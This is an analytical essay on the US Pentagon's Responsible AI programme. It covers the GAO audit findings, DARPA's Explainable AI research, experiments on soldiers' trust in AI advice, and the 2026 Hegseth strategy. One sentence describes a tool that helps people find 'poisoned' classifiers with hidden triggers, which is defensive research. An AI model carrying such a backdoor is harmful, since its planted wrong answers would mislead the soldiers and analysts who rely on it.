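The principles may have been partly a pitch to technology companies. The most direct evidence of whether the companies responded is Bowne's doctoral thesis, which dates from February 2023 and resurfaced online in October 2025. Bowne, an American military lawyer, surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms of different sizes, ages and locations, with varying experience of defence work, and then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their answers. The questions covered how important they considered ethics in AI, whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically, how comfortable they were with lethal uses of their firm's technology, and whether they feared that a defence contract would harm the firm's image.

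Bowne found that AI firms regard the Pentagon as an attractive customer, although contract law and procurement rules were among the biggest obstacles to working with it. The firms preferred negotiable contracts that the department awarded quickly and that let them adjust the product as they developed it, as is usual with machine-learning software. The thesis makes six recommendations. The one on ethics is that the Pentagon should develop an ethical framework with industry, academia and international partners. Others include better contracting practice, staff training and wider use of "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many of the usual procurement rules.

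The survey only weakly supports the claim that ethics attracts suppliers. Bowne conducted it after the Pentagon had begun to promote ethical AI, and there is no earlier survey to compare it with, so it can't show that the principles changed anyone's mind. People who agree to answer a military lawyer's questions about defence contracts are probably friendlier to the Pentagon than people who ignore the invitation. Bowne also surveyed business leaders, whereas the opposition at Google came from employees, after executives had been willing to do the work. A survey of executives in early 2018 might well have found that Google considered the Pentagon an attractive customer.

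Google's later conduct is also weak evidence for the claim. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its leaders cited global competition in AI and the need for democracies to lead it. The Pentagon's ethical principles, by then five years old, may have made the decision easier to defend to staff, but Google's stated reason was much closer to the other half of the 2019 pitch, about dangerous rivals.

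### From suppliers to soldiers

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, published its final report in March 2021. Schmidt chaired the commission, and the vice-chairman was Robert Work, who had launched Project Maven as deputy defence secretary. The commissioners concluded that the United States was unprepared for the AI era. They worried about people inside government refusing to use AI as well as people outside refusing to build it. They argued that if systems behaved unpredictably, leaders wouldn't adopt them, operators wouldn't use them, Congress wouldn't fund them and the public wouldn't support them.

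The commission proposed justified confidence as the remedy and recommended that each armed service and each agency critical to national security have a senior official for responsible AI. It also found that the Pentagon lacked AI talent, and GAO later reported that the commission considered the shortage of such talent one of the greatest obstacles to the country being ready for AI by 2025.

Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks reasoned similarly. In May 2021 she reaffirmed the five principles and set six priorities, or "tenets", for carrying them out. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* followed in June 2022. Three months later, Kamminga complained that the Pentagon had been publicly silent about putting its principles into practice, but that complaint was already at least partly out of date. In her foreword, which MeriTalk quoted, Hicks wrote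 that the 47-page Pathway "helps to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy – and enables us to move faster".

The tenets correspond to different jobs:

| Tenet | What the department planned to do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Set up bodies to oversee AI and decide who answers for it |
| Warfighter trust | Train users, test systems and monitor them in service |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | Provide tools and rules for managing risk from design to retirement |
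| Requirements validation | Write responsible-AI conditions into the formal list of what a system must do |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | Work with companies, universities and allies |
| Workforce | Train, recruit and keep people with the right skills |

Requirements validation may be the most important. A requirement is the military's official statement of what it wants to buy. The contractor builds to it and the testers test against it. If the requirement for a drone specifies its range and payload but not how it should behave when it loses its signal, a contractor can meet it in full and still deliver a dangerous drone.

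The department divided the six tenets into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office. A new central office under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) would provide guidance. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024), the department had formed the CDAO's organisation by merging four older ones, and it reached initial operation in February 2022. The "components", meaning the armed services and defence agencies, would do most of the work. GAO explained that the Pathway also required them to identify the staff and resources for it themselves. An armed service that wanted a responsible-AI team would therefore have to take people from other work.

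### What is wrong with hesitancy?

Hicks's claim depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers and commanders hesitate to adopt AI because they are unsure whether a system is allowed and whether it works. The second is that Responsible AI gives them rules and test results that settle these doubts, so they adopt AI sooner.

The argument is convincing when the doubt is about rules. Suppose an air base has software that predicts engine failures, but the maintenance chief doesn't know whose signature she needs before relying on it. She may wait for months to avoid getting into trouble. A one-page procedure would end the delay without harming anyone.

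Doubt about the machine is different, because testing can increase it. If testers find that the software misses one failing engine in five, the maintenance chief should hesitate more. Across many systems, testing should speed up adoption of the good ones and stop or delay adoption of the bad ones, so its effect on total adoption depends on how many of each there are. The Pentagon would be better off either way, but "eliminating hesitancy" describes only the faster adoption of good systems. An official who took the phrase literally would regard a bad test result as a failure of the programme.

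CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, the office at the centre of the programme, was meant to accelerate AI adoption by building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, "while also streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". The same small office therefore had to examine AI critically and help it past obstacles. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar dual role, both promoting and regulating nuclear power. Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it put promotion ahead of regulation. The Responsible AI Division was much less powerful and could not license anything, but its staff had the same reason to be lenient with a system that their superiors wanted in service.

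Defenders could reply that the Pathway addressed people with no particular interest in ethics. A colonel with a fielding deadline is more likely to read a document about moving faster than one about restraint. That is a good reason to write the foreword as Hicks did, but a weaker reason to judge the programme by adoption, because the colonel is already under plenty of pressure to move quickly.

### Rules that don't depend on adoption

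Many of the planned practices follow from the adoption argument. Commanders who want to use AI would need trained operators, documentation that operators can understand, tests under realistic conditions and someone to monitor for drops in performance, even if the Pentagon had never published an ethical principle.

The principle that AI should be equitable covers bias against both soldiers and foreign civilians, but the adoption argument applies mainly to soldiers. If a speech-recognition tool doesn't understand soldiers with southern accents, they will complain and the tool will go unused, so the Pentagon has a motive to correct it. Concern for adoption gives it almost no motive to correct errors that fall on foreign civilians.

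Some of the Pentagon's firmest rules on military AI came from outside its Responsible AI programme. The Pentagon has required lawyers to review new weapons under the law of war since the 1970s. A 2012 directive, updated in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. These reviews can help adoption, since a commander may trust a weapon more once lawyers have cleared it. But the two rounds of senior approval also cause delay, which the Pentagon accepted because it feared that such weapons might attack the wrong target.

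In the invented example from the previous section, a force stopped testing when a month's delay became a bigger disadvantage. A legal duty would still apply in that situation. An attack aimed at civilians is just as unlawful when the army is in a hurry. Officials can interpret a legal duty narrowly, and "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves them a lot of room to do so, but they can't drop the duty merely because it has stopped being useful.

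Suppliers and soldiers also want different things, which arguments about advantage tend to hide. Before trusting a targeting model, a soldier might want to know what data it learned from and where it fails, but the company that built it may consider the data a trade secret. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Air Force, responding to the auditors, complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics. The Pentagon can demand disclosure and lose some suppliers, or accept secrecy and lose some trust among users. Either choice can count as responsible AI's contribution to strength or as a drawback, depending on the version of the argument.

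### The 2024 memorandum

The White House made the same argument in October 2024, when President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI. His national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, presented it in a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. Sullivan urged the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI much faster, and denied that safety would hold them back. He said that "uncertainty breeds caution", and that agencies that doubted a system's safety and reliability would be slower to experiment with it and to use it. He compared AI to the early railways, where safety standards had allowed trains to run faster.

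The comparison is a good one, but it supports a slightly different point from the one Sullivan wanted to make. Air brakes did let trains run faster and heavier, and American railways fitted them to passenger trains fairly readily. They were slower to fit them to freight trains, where the people at risk were mostly their own brakemen, who climbed along the roofs of moving cars to set the brakes by hand. The companies stood to gain from air brakes, but they adopted them everywhere only after Congress made them compulsory in 1893, along with automatic couplers.

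The framework issued with the memorandum contained some compulsory rules. It forbade agencies to use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, or to remove humans from the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. For "high-impact" uses it required risk assessments, testing, monitoring and human oversight, though agency officials could grant waivers.

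One prohibition barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless the system was rigorously tested and overseen by trained staff who were responsible for the result. The Israeli phone-mast algorithm performed the same task. The drafters must have been concerned about civilian deaths, or at least about the scandal that a mistake would cause.

Biden signed the memorandum less than three months before leaving office, and President Trump's NSPM-11 replaced it about 20 months later, in June 2026. A presidential memorandum binds agencies only as long as the sitting president keeps it in force. The reviews based on older Pentagon directives and the law of war have proved harder to remove.

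### What the auditors found

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how much of the Responsible AI programme the Pentagon had put into practice. A Senate committee had asked for the review in 2024. GAO largely accepted the Pentagon's own reasoning, arguing that the department must speed up AI responsibly "so that warfighters can quickly and confidently adopt it".

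Appointing responsible-AI leads in its components was one of the first lines of effort that the department completed. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines were still unfinished, according to CDAO records described in EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), which means the department had finished about 55 percent of them in almost four years. That figure gives some indication of effort but little of safety, because writing a guide and changing how the department tests weapons might each count as one line.

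To see how the tenets worked in practice, the auditors surveyed ten components between 12 June and 14 August 2025: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies dealing with military intelligence, maps and satellite imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one AI use case, such as automatic target recognition or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence.

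Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to its case. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps towards oversight activities. The gaps were larger when the questions moved from committees to the systems themselves:

| Gap in the selected case | Components out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |
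| The office had not identified operational risks | 4 |
| The respondent did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output | 3 |

The four cases without matching requirements are the most worrying. Those components may well have had oversight bodies, but an oversight body with no requirement to enforce can only ask a contractor to be careful. However, a team might have tested a system thoroughly without using the Pathway's vocabulary in its requirements. The four offices that had not identified operational risks are harder to excuse, because almost any safety method starts with considering what might go wrong.

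None of these fractions applies to the Pentagon as a whole, and Bot Mutiny and EconoTimes both report that the auditors warned of this. The department had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher. Even if the ten cases had been drawn at random, finding four without matching requirements would be compatible with a department-wide share of anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. The auditors did not draw them at random, so even that range understates the uncertainty. The survey can still establish that such gaps existed in some of the country's main armed services and defence agencies three years after the Pathway.

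The survey also closed on 14 August 2025, theVERY day Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg issued a memo moving the CDAO under the official in charge of research and engineering. Until then the CDAO had reported directly to the deputy secretary. Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes the move, whose stated purpose was to drive AI adoption. Most of the survey answers therefore describe the programme before that reorganisation and before the January 2026 strategy changed what Responsible AI meant.

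### A council that stopped meeting

The Responsible AI Working Council, which dated from May 2021, was the department's body for resolving problems between components. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. During that time, officials from four components had problems that they thought collaboration would have eased. Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating their share of the Pathway, and Bot Mutiny reports that the Air Force struggled to learn what other components were doing while it built its own oversight system.

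The lapse began in late 2024, around the time of Sullivan's speech and before Trump took office. CDAO officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management. Some of this was also safety work. The staff seems to have been too small to keep earlier responsible-AI projects going as it took on new ones.

The episode is some of the better evidence for Hicks's reasoning. Officials found their work harder when the council stopped meeting, as one would expect if clear rules and shared practices save time. But nobody in the department appears to have treated the lapse as a threat to speed. The council had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, so its members broke no rule by not meeting. It still had no charter when the auditors reported, and they warned that the council could lapse again.

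A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO, including one for an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports this figure. That is one person for every 126 known use cases. The ratio somewhat overstates the shortage, because the components were supposed to oversee their own systems, but three people would struggle even to write guidance for so many kinds of AI and keep it up to date.

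A general shortage of skilled people might explain some of the vacancies. In December 2023 GAO had recommended that the Pentagon finish defining and identifying its AI workforce, and it still lists that recommendation as open. It is difficult to fill gaps in a workforce that has not been fully identified. But CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff while the office was restructuring. They did not report searching for candidates and failing to find them.

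This is hard to reconcile with the advantage argument. If Responsible AI speeds up adoption, a department that puts speed first should be hiring people to do it, and the Pentagon could easily afford seven more salaries. Either its leaders did not believe the argument, or they believed it in general but kept finding something more urgent to do. The second seems more likely for the period before 2025, because the officials who neglected the council had themselves been promoting Responsible AI.

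In November 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General found that the CDAO had been working on AI strategy and policy but that "action is required to ensure effective governance". GAO accepted documents alone as meeting one earlier recommendation, because the Pentagon had included the principles of GAO's own accountability framework in its 2023 AI strategy and in guidance to the components. That may have been a fair reading of the recommendation, but the later survey found components whose systems had no requirements matching those documents.

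The survey did not test the programme's central claim, that Responsible AI speeds up adoption and makes systems fail less often. The auditors counted bodies, posts and finished tasks. The Pentagon could test the claim by comparing components that have a well-staffed responsible-AI team with those that don't. It could measure how long each takes to get from a prototype to a system in service, how many projects each cancels on the way, and how often the finished systems fail. The cancellations would matter most, because a team that never stopped a project would look fast but might be useless.

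The auditors instead recommended two modest steps, a charter for the council and action on the Responsible AI Division's need for staff. The department agreed to both by email. Both were still open in late October 2026, with no completion date.

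## Explainability as a military requirement

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, tested part of the case for responsible AI before the Pathway appeared. In August 2016 it invited companies and universities to build AI that could give reasons for its output. Its Explainable AI programme (XAI) ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested the resulting systems on thousands of people.

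### Why soldiers were supposed to need explanations

DARPA's case for explainability was mainly about usefulness. At the launch, Gunning (2016) argued in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that machine learning offered the military tremendous benefits, but that users would get less out of it if it couldn't explain its decisions. They needed explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their new artificial partners, and appropriate trust is much the same as justified confidence.

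The programme was meant for two kinds of user. One was an intelligence analyst whose software searches huge collections of video and recommends things to look at. According to Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, such software often raises false alarms, and the analyst has to decide which recommendations to report. The other was an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission and must decide afterwards which jobs to give it next.

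DARPA chose 11 teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. Gunning had expected each team to cost between $800,000 and $2 million a year. At that rate, the 11 teams would have cost $35 million to $88 million over four years.

DARPA also assumed that the most accurate methods tend to be the hardest to explain. Gunning labelled part of his graph of this trade-off "notional", meaning that part showed an expectation rather than a measurement. If DARPA was right, an army that insists on explanations may have to accept a less accurate system. The programme aimed to reduce that loss of accuracy.

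### Three ways to explain an answer

When a neural network labels a photograph "tank", it has scored every possible label and "tank" scored highest. Software can work backwards through the network to estimate how much each part of the picture raised that score, then show the result as a heat map. A team at the defence contractor Raytheon BBN used highlighting of this kind in a system that answered questions about images. If the hottest patch is on the snow behind the tank, the network has probably learned to associate tanks with snow. A hot patch on the turret may reassure the analyst, but the map shows only where the evidence was, and the network may be treating any long tube as a gun.

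A team at Rutgers University built software that explained a model's answers using examples from its training data. The software estimated what a person would learn from each image, then chose the few that would best teach them why the model had reached its answer. The team tested it on scans for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury. A radiologist would see the new scan next to earlier ones that the model had learned from, some with a collapsed lung and some without. Turek reported in *Explainable AI (XAI)* that radiologists in a user study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition. They had learned how the algorithm behaved, which is useful but doesn't tell them when it is right.

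Another approach tests the network without examining its inner workings. Software hides the turret, then the tracks, then the background, records how the answer changes each time, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model might show that the answer depends mostly on the turret. This works even when suppliers keep the inside of their models secret, a practice the Air Force complained about. But the simple model is an approximation, and it may be wrong in the unusual cases where an analyst most wants help.

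### What the programme found

The Naval Research Laboratory was the programme's evaluator. Under its framework, teams would compare people using an AI system with explanations, the same system without them, the same system with partial explanations, and an ordinary system that couldn't explain anything. They would measure how satisfied users were, how well users could predict the system's behaviour, how well they did the task, and whether they knew when to trust the system.

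About 12,700 people took part in the programme's user studies. Some 10,800 of them worked through the experiments unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Turek, who presented the results for DARPA, listed these among the main lessons:

- Users preferred AI that explained its decisions to AI that didn't.
- Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for them to help.
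- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.
- Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.

Users generally liked the explanations, but the explanations improved their work only under certain conditions. Turek gave no figures for either effect, and his source was an evaluation report from May 2019, only about halfway through the programme. This makes it hard to say how much explanations would improve an analyst's work.

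In *Explaining autonomous drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021) marked risks on maps to help users interpret drones' flight plans. People who saw the explanations after making their decision learned little from them about which drone was better for a mission. The researchers suggested that explanations would be more useful before the decision. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the disappointing result, and it needs its own test.

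Turek had firmer numbers on how explanation improved the machines themselves. A team at the University of California, Berkeley used explanation software to check whether a classifier was relying on the same kind of evidence as in training, and to correct it if not. Accuracy rose from 87.5 to 88.9 percent on pictures of similar aircraft, and from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds. Another tool helped people find "poisoned" classifiers, which have a hidden trigger planted in them to cause wrong answers. People using the tool did better than the automated detectors of September 2020.

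Explanations may therefore be more useful to the engineers who test a system than to the soldiers who use it, because an engineer has hours to study a heat map and can repair the fault it reveals. A gunner must accept or reject the system's answer within seconds.

### What later studies found

Later research has mostly weakened the case for giving users explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted an AI's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. It lists explanations that give examples or highlight features as having no effect on this, though only four of the studies concern those two methods. A study of "deductive" explanations had a better result.

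Raees and Papangelis also noted that researchers have often found that explanations cause over-reliance, meaning people accept wrong advice. This may still be compatible with DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. Anyone can recognise the mistake when a heat map is centred on the snow, but a sensible-looking heat map makes a wrong answer more convincing.

"Cognitive forcing" was more promising. It makes people think for themselves, for instance by having them commit to an answer before they see the machine's. This takes time, which soldiers may not have. The evidence also comes mostly from civilians. Of the 22 experiments, 20 used lay people or online workers, many of them on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

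Larger reviews have examined whether people and AI work well together. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons and found that people with AI did about half a standard deviation better than people alone, which means the average person with AI would beat about 70 percent of those without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did about a third of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) had found a somewhat smaller shortfall across 106 experiments.

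Results varied widely between tasks, so these averages can't predict how a particular targeting cell would perform. But they show that adding a human to a good machine, or a good machine to a skilled human, can easily worsen the results. A military might still keep the human for legal or moral reasons, but it shouldn't assume that the human will catch the machine's errors.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether explanations improve decisions beyond what the AI's answer already does, or mainly make people more confident. Its first experiment tested this by showing people the answer and the explanation in separate steps.

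### Aircraft, cadets and cameras

Soldiers can make mistakes by trusting machines too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two friendly-fire accidents that killed three airmen. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) attribute the accidents partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

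In a study published in its final form in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn tested these tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

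People who knew least about AI had about a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after advice from an AI. The chance was 25 percent for people with some background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. People who viewed AI more positively were also more likely to act on its advice, which supports the Pentagon's claim that trust speeds adoption.

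But switching wasn't necessarily a mistake. Half the advice was right, and participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many had good reason to want help. The switching rate therefore shows how much people used the adviser, but is weak evidence of whether they used it well. Describing an AI as extensively tested also made little difference, raising switching by less than two percentage points in Horowitz and Kahn's regression.

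Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. This time they counted mistakes. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 percent. When the researchers counted only rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, the rates were about 8 and 18 percent.

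The two groups had almost the same average trust in AI, 0.61 for the cadets and 0.59 for the public on a scale from 0 to 1. In the combined sample, trust didn't significantly predict whether people followed wrong advice. A ministry that had surveyed only trust would have missed that one group made this mistake half as often as the other.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' results, but admit they can't prove it. Knowledge of AI didn't significantly predict mistakes, which counts against the simplest version of that explanation. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, identifying 77 percent correctly during practice, compared with the public's 52 percent, though the adjusted figures account for this difference. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used an AI chatbot.

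The study's other main result is less reliable. Cadets and members of the public apparently rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds. Kahn and colleagues say they looked only at rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the totals seem too large for that. The cadets played 1,180 easier rounds, about four-ninths of which, or 524, should have included AI advice. The paper counts 516, almost as many. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, and it may count cadets who kept a correct answer as having rejected correct advice.

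Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the adviser was described as well tested, even though it was right no more often than the untested one. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of justified confidence, and in real life it would be sensible to listen more to a tested system. But the cadets were responding to a claim about testing that they couldn't check. Careless use of words such as "red-teamed" could mislead a well-trained officer in the same way.

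In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report an experiment for the Australian Army that came closer to an actual decision to fire. Trainee officers played a gunner protecting soldiers on reconnaissance. In 20-second video clips, a person appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct on-screen labels of the kind AI would generate, while others had wrong labels or none.

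The labels had no statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. After testing 54 trainees, the researchers suspected that the clips had been too clear for anyone to need labels, so they blurred the clips and tested another 27, but still found no significant effect. An oddly shaped camera mattered far more. In the clear clips, the researchers' model gave trainees a 94 percent chance of deciding correctly about a man in uniform with a rifle, even with a wrong label. When he held the camera instead, the chance fell to 32 percent, because most trainees shot him. They were usually confident that they had been right.

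The null result is weaker evidence than it seems because the study had only 27 participants. In the blurred version of the same scene, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 percent with a wrong label and 70 percent with no label. This large and strange difference could easily be due to chance, but the study could just as easily have missed a real effect of the same size.

The labels were wrong half the time, and many trainees stopped trusting them after the first mistake they noticed. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues take this as evidence that trust in AI is fragile, but ignoring such unreliable labels was the correct response. A system that was right 95% of the time would deserve more trust, but the experiment can't show whether trainees would trust it more.

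None of these three experiments gave participants an explanation of the AI's advice. They provide evidence about the effects of trust, but the evidence that explanations produce the right kind of trust still comes mainly from civilians.

### More trust or better judgement

Raising trust and raising justified confidence are different goals, as an invented example can illustrate. An analyst and her software disagree about whether each of 100 vehicles is military or civilian. The software is right about 60 and she is right about the other 40. At first she accepts the software's answer half the time, whether it is right or wrong. The table compares this starting point with a campaign that only makes her trust the software more, and with training that helps her recognise its mistakes.

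| | Follows it when it is right (of 60) | Follows it when it is wrong (of 40) | Total times she follows it | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| After the trust campaign | 48 | 32 | 80 | 56 |
| After the training | 45 | 10 | 55 | 75 |

The campaign does some good because the software is right more often than she is. But if she trusted it completely, she would reach only 60 correct decisions, and her review would add nothing. The training produces far better decisions but hardly changes how often she follows the software, so a ministry that measured usage would prefer the campaign.

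It also matters what people trust a system to do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) draws on psychological research to separate trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. A targeting system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without accounting for nearby civilians, while a system with safeguards might strike less reliably because it sometimes does not fire. A heat map highlighting the turret could give operators good reason to believe the target is a tank, but it wouldn't help them decide whether to fire at a tank parked beside a school.

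For XAI, DARPA rightly set out to measure appropriate trust, which its evaluation plan defined as knowing when to rely on a system and when not to. Turek listed vaguer lessons, including that users prefer explanations and that "advisability", which lets users correct a system with their own advice, improved trust "significantly beyond explanations alone".

Later Pentagon documents adopted justified confidence as the goal, but their plans were mostly to measure the AI systems themselves. The Pathway's tests supply the evidence on which confidence should rest, but they don't show whether operators' reliance matches that evidence. GAO's survey didn't measure that either.

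The missing measurement wouldn't be hard to make. A unit could mix cases with known answers into its exercises, have operators record their own judgement before seeing the AI's, and count how often they followed the AI when it was right and when it was wrong. A few hundred West Point cadets have done something similar in about 12 minutes each.

### From explanations to benchmarks

DARPA has since put more of its effort into measuring AI systems directly. In the same presentation as the XAI results, Turek asked how to evaluate decisions that have no right answer, such as those where every option does harm. The proposal was to give the same difficult scenarios to trusted human decision-makers and to an AI, identify the pattern in each one's choices, and calculate how closely the AI matched the people.

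In 2022 DARPA announced In the Moment, a programme that applies this idea to medical triage on the battlefield. Two more programmes followed in 2024. AI Quantified looks for mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do, and ASIMOV develops benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it.

These programmes suit the advantage argument better than explanations do, because a commander with no time to interpret a heat map can still use a reliable score. But the value of a score for matching human decisions depends on how good those decisions are, and an AI that closely matched the Australian trainees would have shot the man with the camera.

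## The Pentagon's 2026 redefinition and its dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, signed a six-page AI strategy for the Pentagon. It required a benchmark for the "objectivity" of AI models, and one section, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", redefined Responsible AI. Less than two months later, after a dispute over a contract term from that section, Hegseth declared Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, a risk to national security.

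### Objectivity in place of ethics

In a single-paragraph section of the memo, Hegseth banned models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and told the department to use models free from any supplier's usage policy that might limit lawful military applications. He gave the CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for objectivity, and the acquisition office 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which would therefore override the 2022 Pathway wherever the two conflicted.

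Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) pointed out that the strategy doesn't mention ethical use. Hegseth didn't repeal the five principles of 2020. One of them, reliability, requires each system to have explicit, well-defined uses, but a contract that permits any lawful use defines none. The department can still write its own list of approved uses for each system, but the supplier, which often knows most about where a model fails, can no longer insist on one.

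Objectivity now covers some of what reliability used to cover, and the idea behind this is sensible. An analyst might ask a model how many civilians a foreign militia has killed. She needs the best estimate, whichever side it embarrasses, but a model trained to avoid offence might give her a vague or wrong answer. A good benchmark would catch this problem before the Pentagon bought the model, and would be a real safety practice.

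Hegseth named two "primary" criteria for buying models: objectivity, and delivery of the latest model within 30 days of its public release. Neither measures how often a model fails at a military task, and a model free of political bias can still misread a satellite image.

### The case for speed

Hegseth reasons from the belief that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". Commercial models improve so quickly that a force which takes two years to approve one goes to war with an inferior tool. If a new model makes half as many mistakes as the old one, delay is also a safety problem, because soldiers must keep using the less reliable model. Long trials before fielding suit tanks better than software, which engineers can often fix within days of learning about a fault. The Department of War therefore plans to learn through "continuous field experimentation"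 by small teams that are accountable for their results.

There is also a democratic argument. Congress and the president, whom voters can remove, decide what the armed forces may do. The managers of an AI company are unelected, so a general should not have to answer to them by consulting a supplier's terms of service before a lawful operation.

Hegseth concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He is right as far as he is answering people who demand perfect alignment, because no developer has achieved it and a military that waited for it would never field an AI system.

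It is far too broad as a rule for a whole department. It covers seven "pace-setting projects", which range from AI agents for office work to agents that support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). A misfiled report wastes a few hours, but a targeting agent's mistake can kill people. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk for any of the projects.

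He also told staff to judge risks "as if we were at war". In the terms of the earlier worked example, he made a month's delay count as more harmful for every project, whether or not anyone needed it urgently. The United States was at war with Iran seven weeks later, so some of those systems were urgently needed.

The strategy's measures of success favour speed too. The CDAO must track how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what difference it makes to missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Assessments of mission impact could include the AI's mistakes, but funding based on usage alone would reward projects whose users trust the AI, whether or not that trust is justified.

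### What a board can waive

Hegseth created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" to clear away the blockers, among which he had listed testing and evaluation. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning anything that the Pentagon imposed on itself and that Congress did not write into law. That makes the legal basis of each safeguard very important:

| Safeguard | Legal basis | What has happened to it |
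|---|---|---|
| Ethical principles, Pathway and responsible-AI posts | Department policy, defended largely as a way to speed adoption | Missing from the strategy, with most of the CDAO's posts unfilled, as GAO found |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Department policy, with reporting duties set by Congress | In force in mid-2026, but open to waiver |
| Legal reviews of new weapons | Department policy, backed by the law of war | The strategy does not mention them |
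| Independent operational testing | Statute | The office survives with about half its staff |
| Assessment of AI models already in use | Statute, passed in December 2025 | First assessments due by January 2028 |

The safeguards that rested only on the advantage argument, the claim that Responsible AI made adoption faster, have held up worst. Once Hegseth decided that speed came from removing rules, that argument no longer protected them. No law required them either, so nobody had to abolish them.

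Directive 3000.09 has lasted better, although it is weaker than people often assume. It requires only "appropriate levels" of human judgement, not the "meaningful human control" that Defense One described as the Pentagon's standard. As Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold explain in *The NDAA* (2026), a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then choose and attack targets by itself. In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary can waive both rounds of senior approval.

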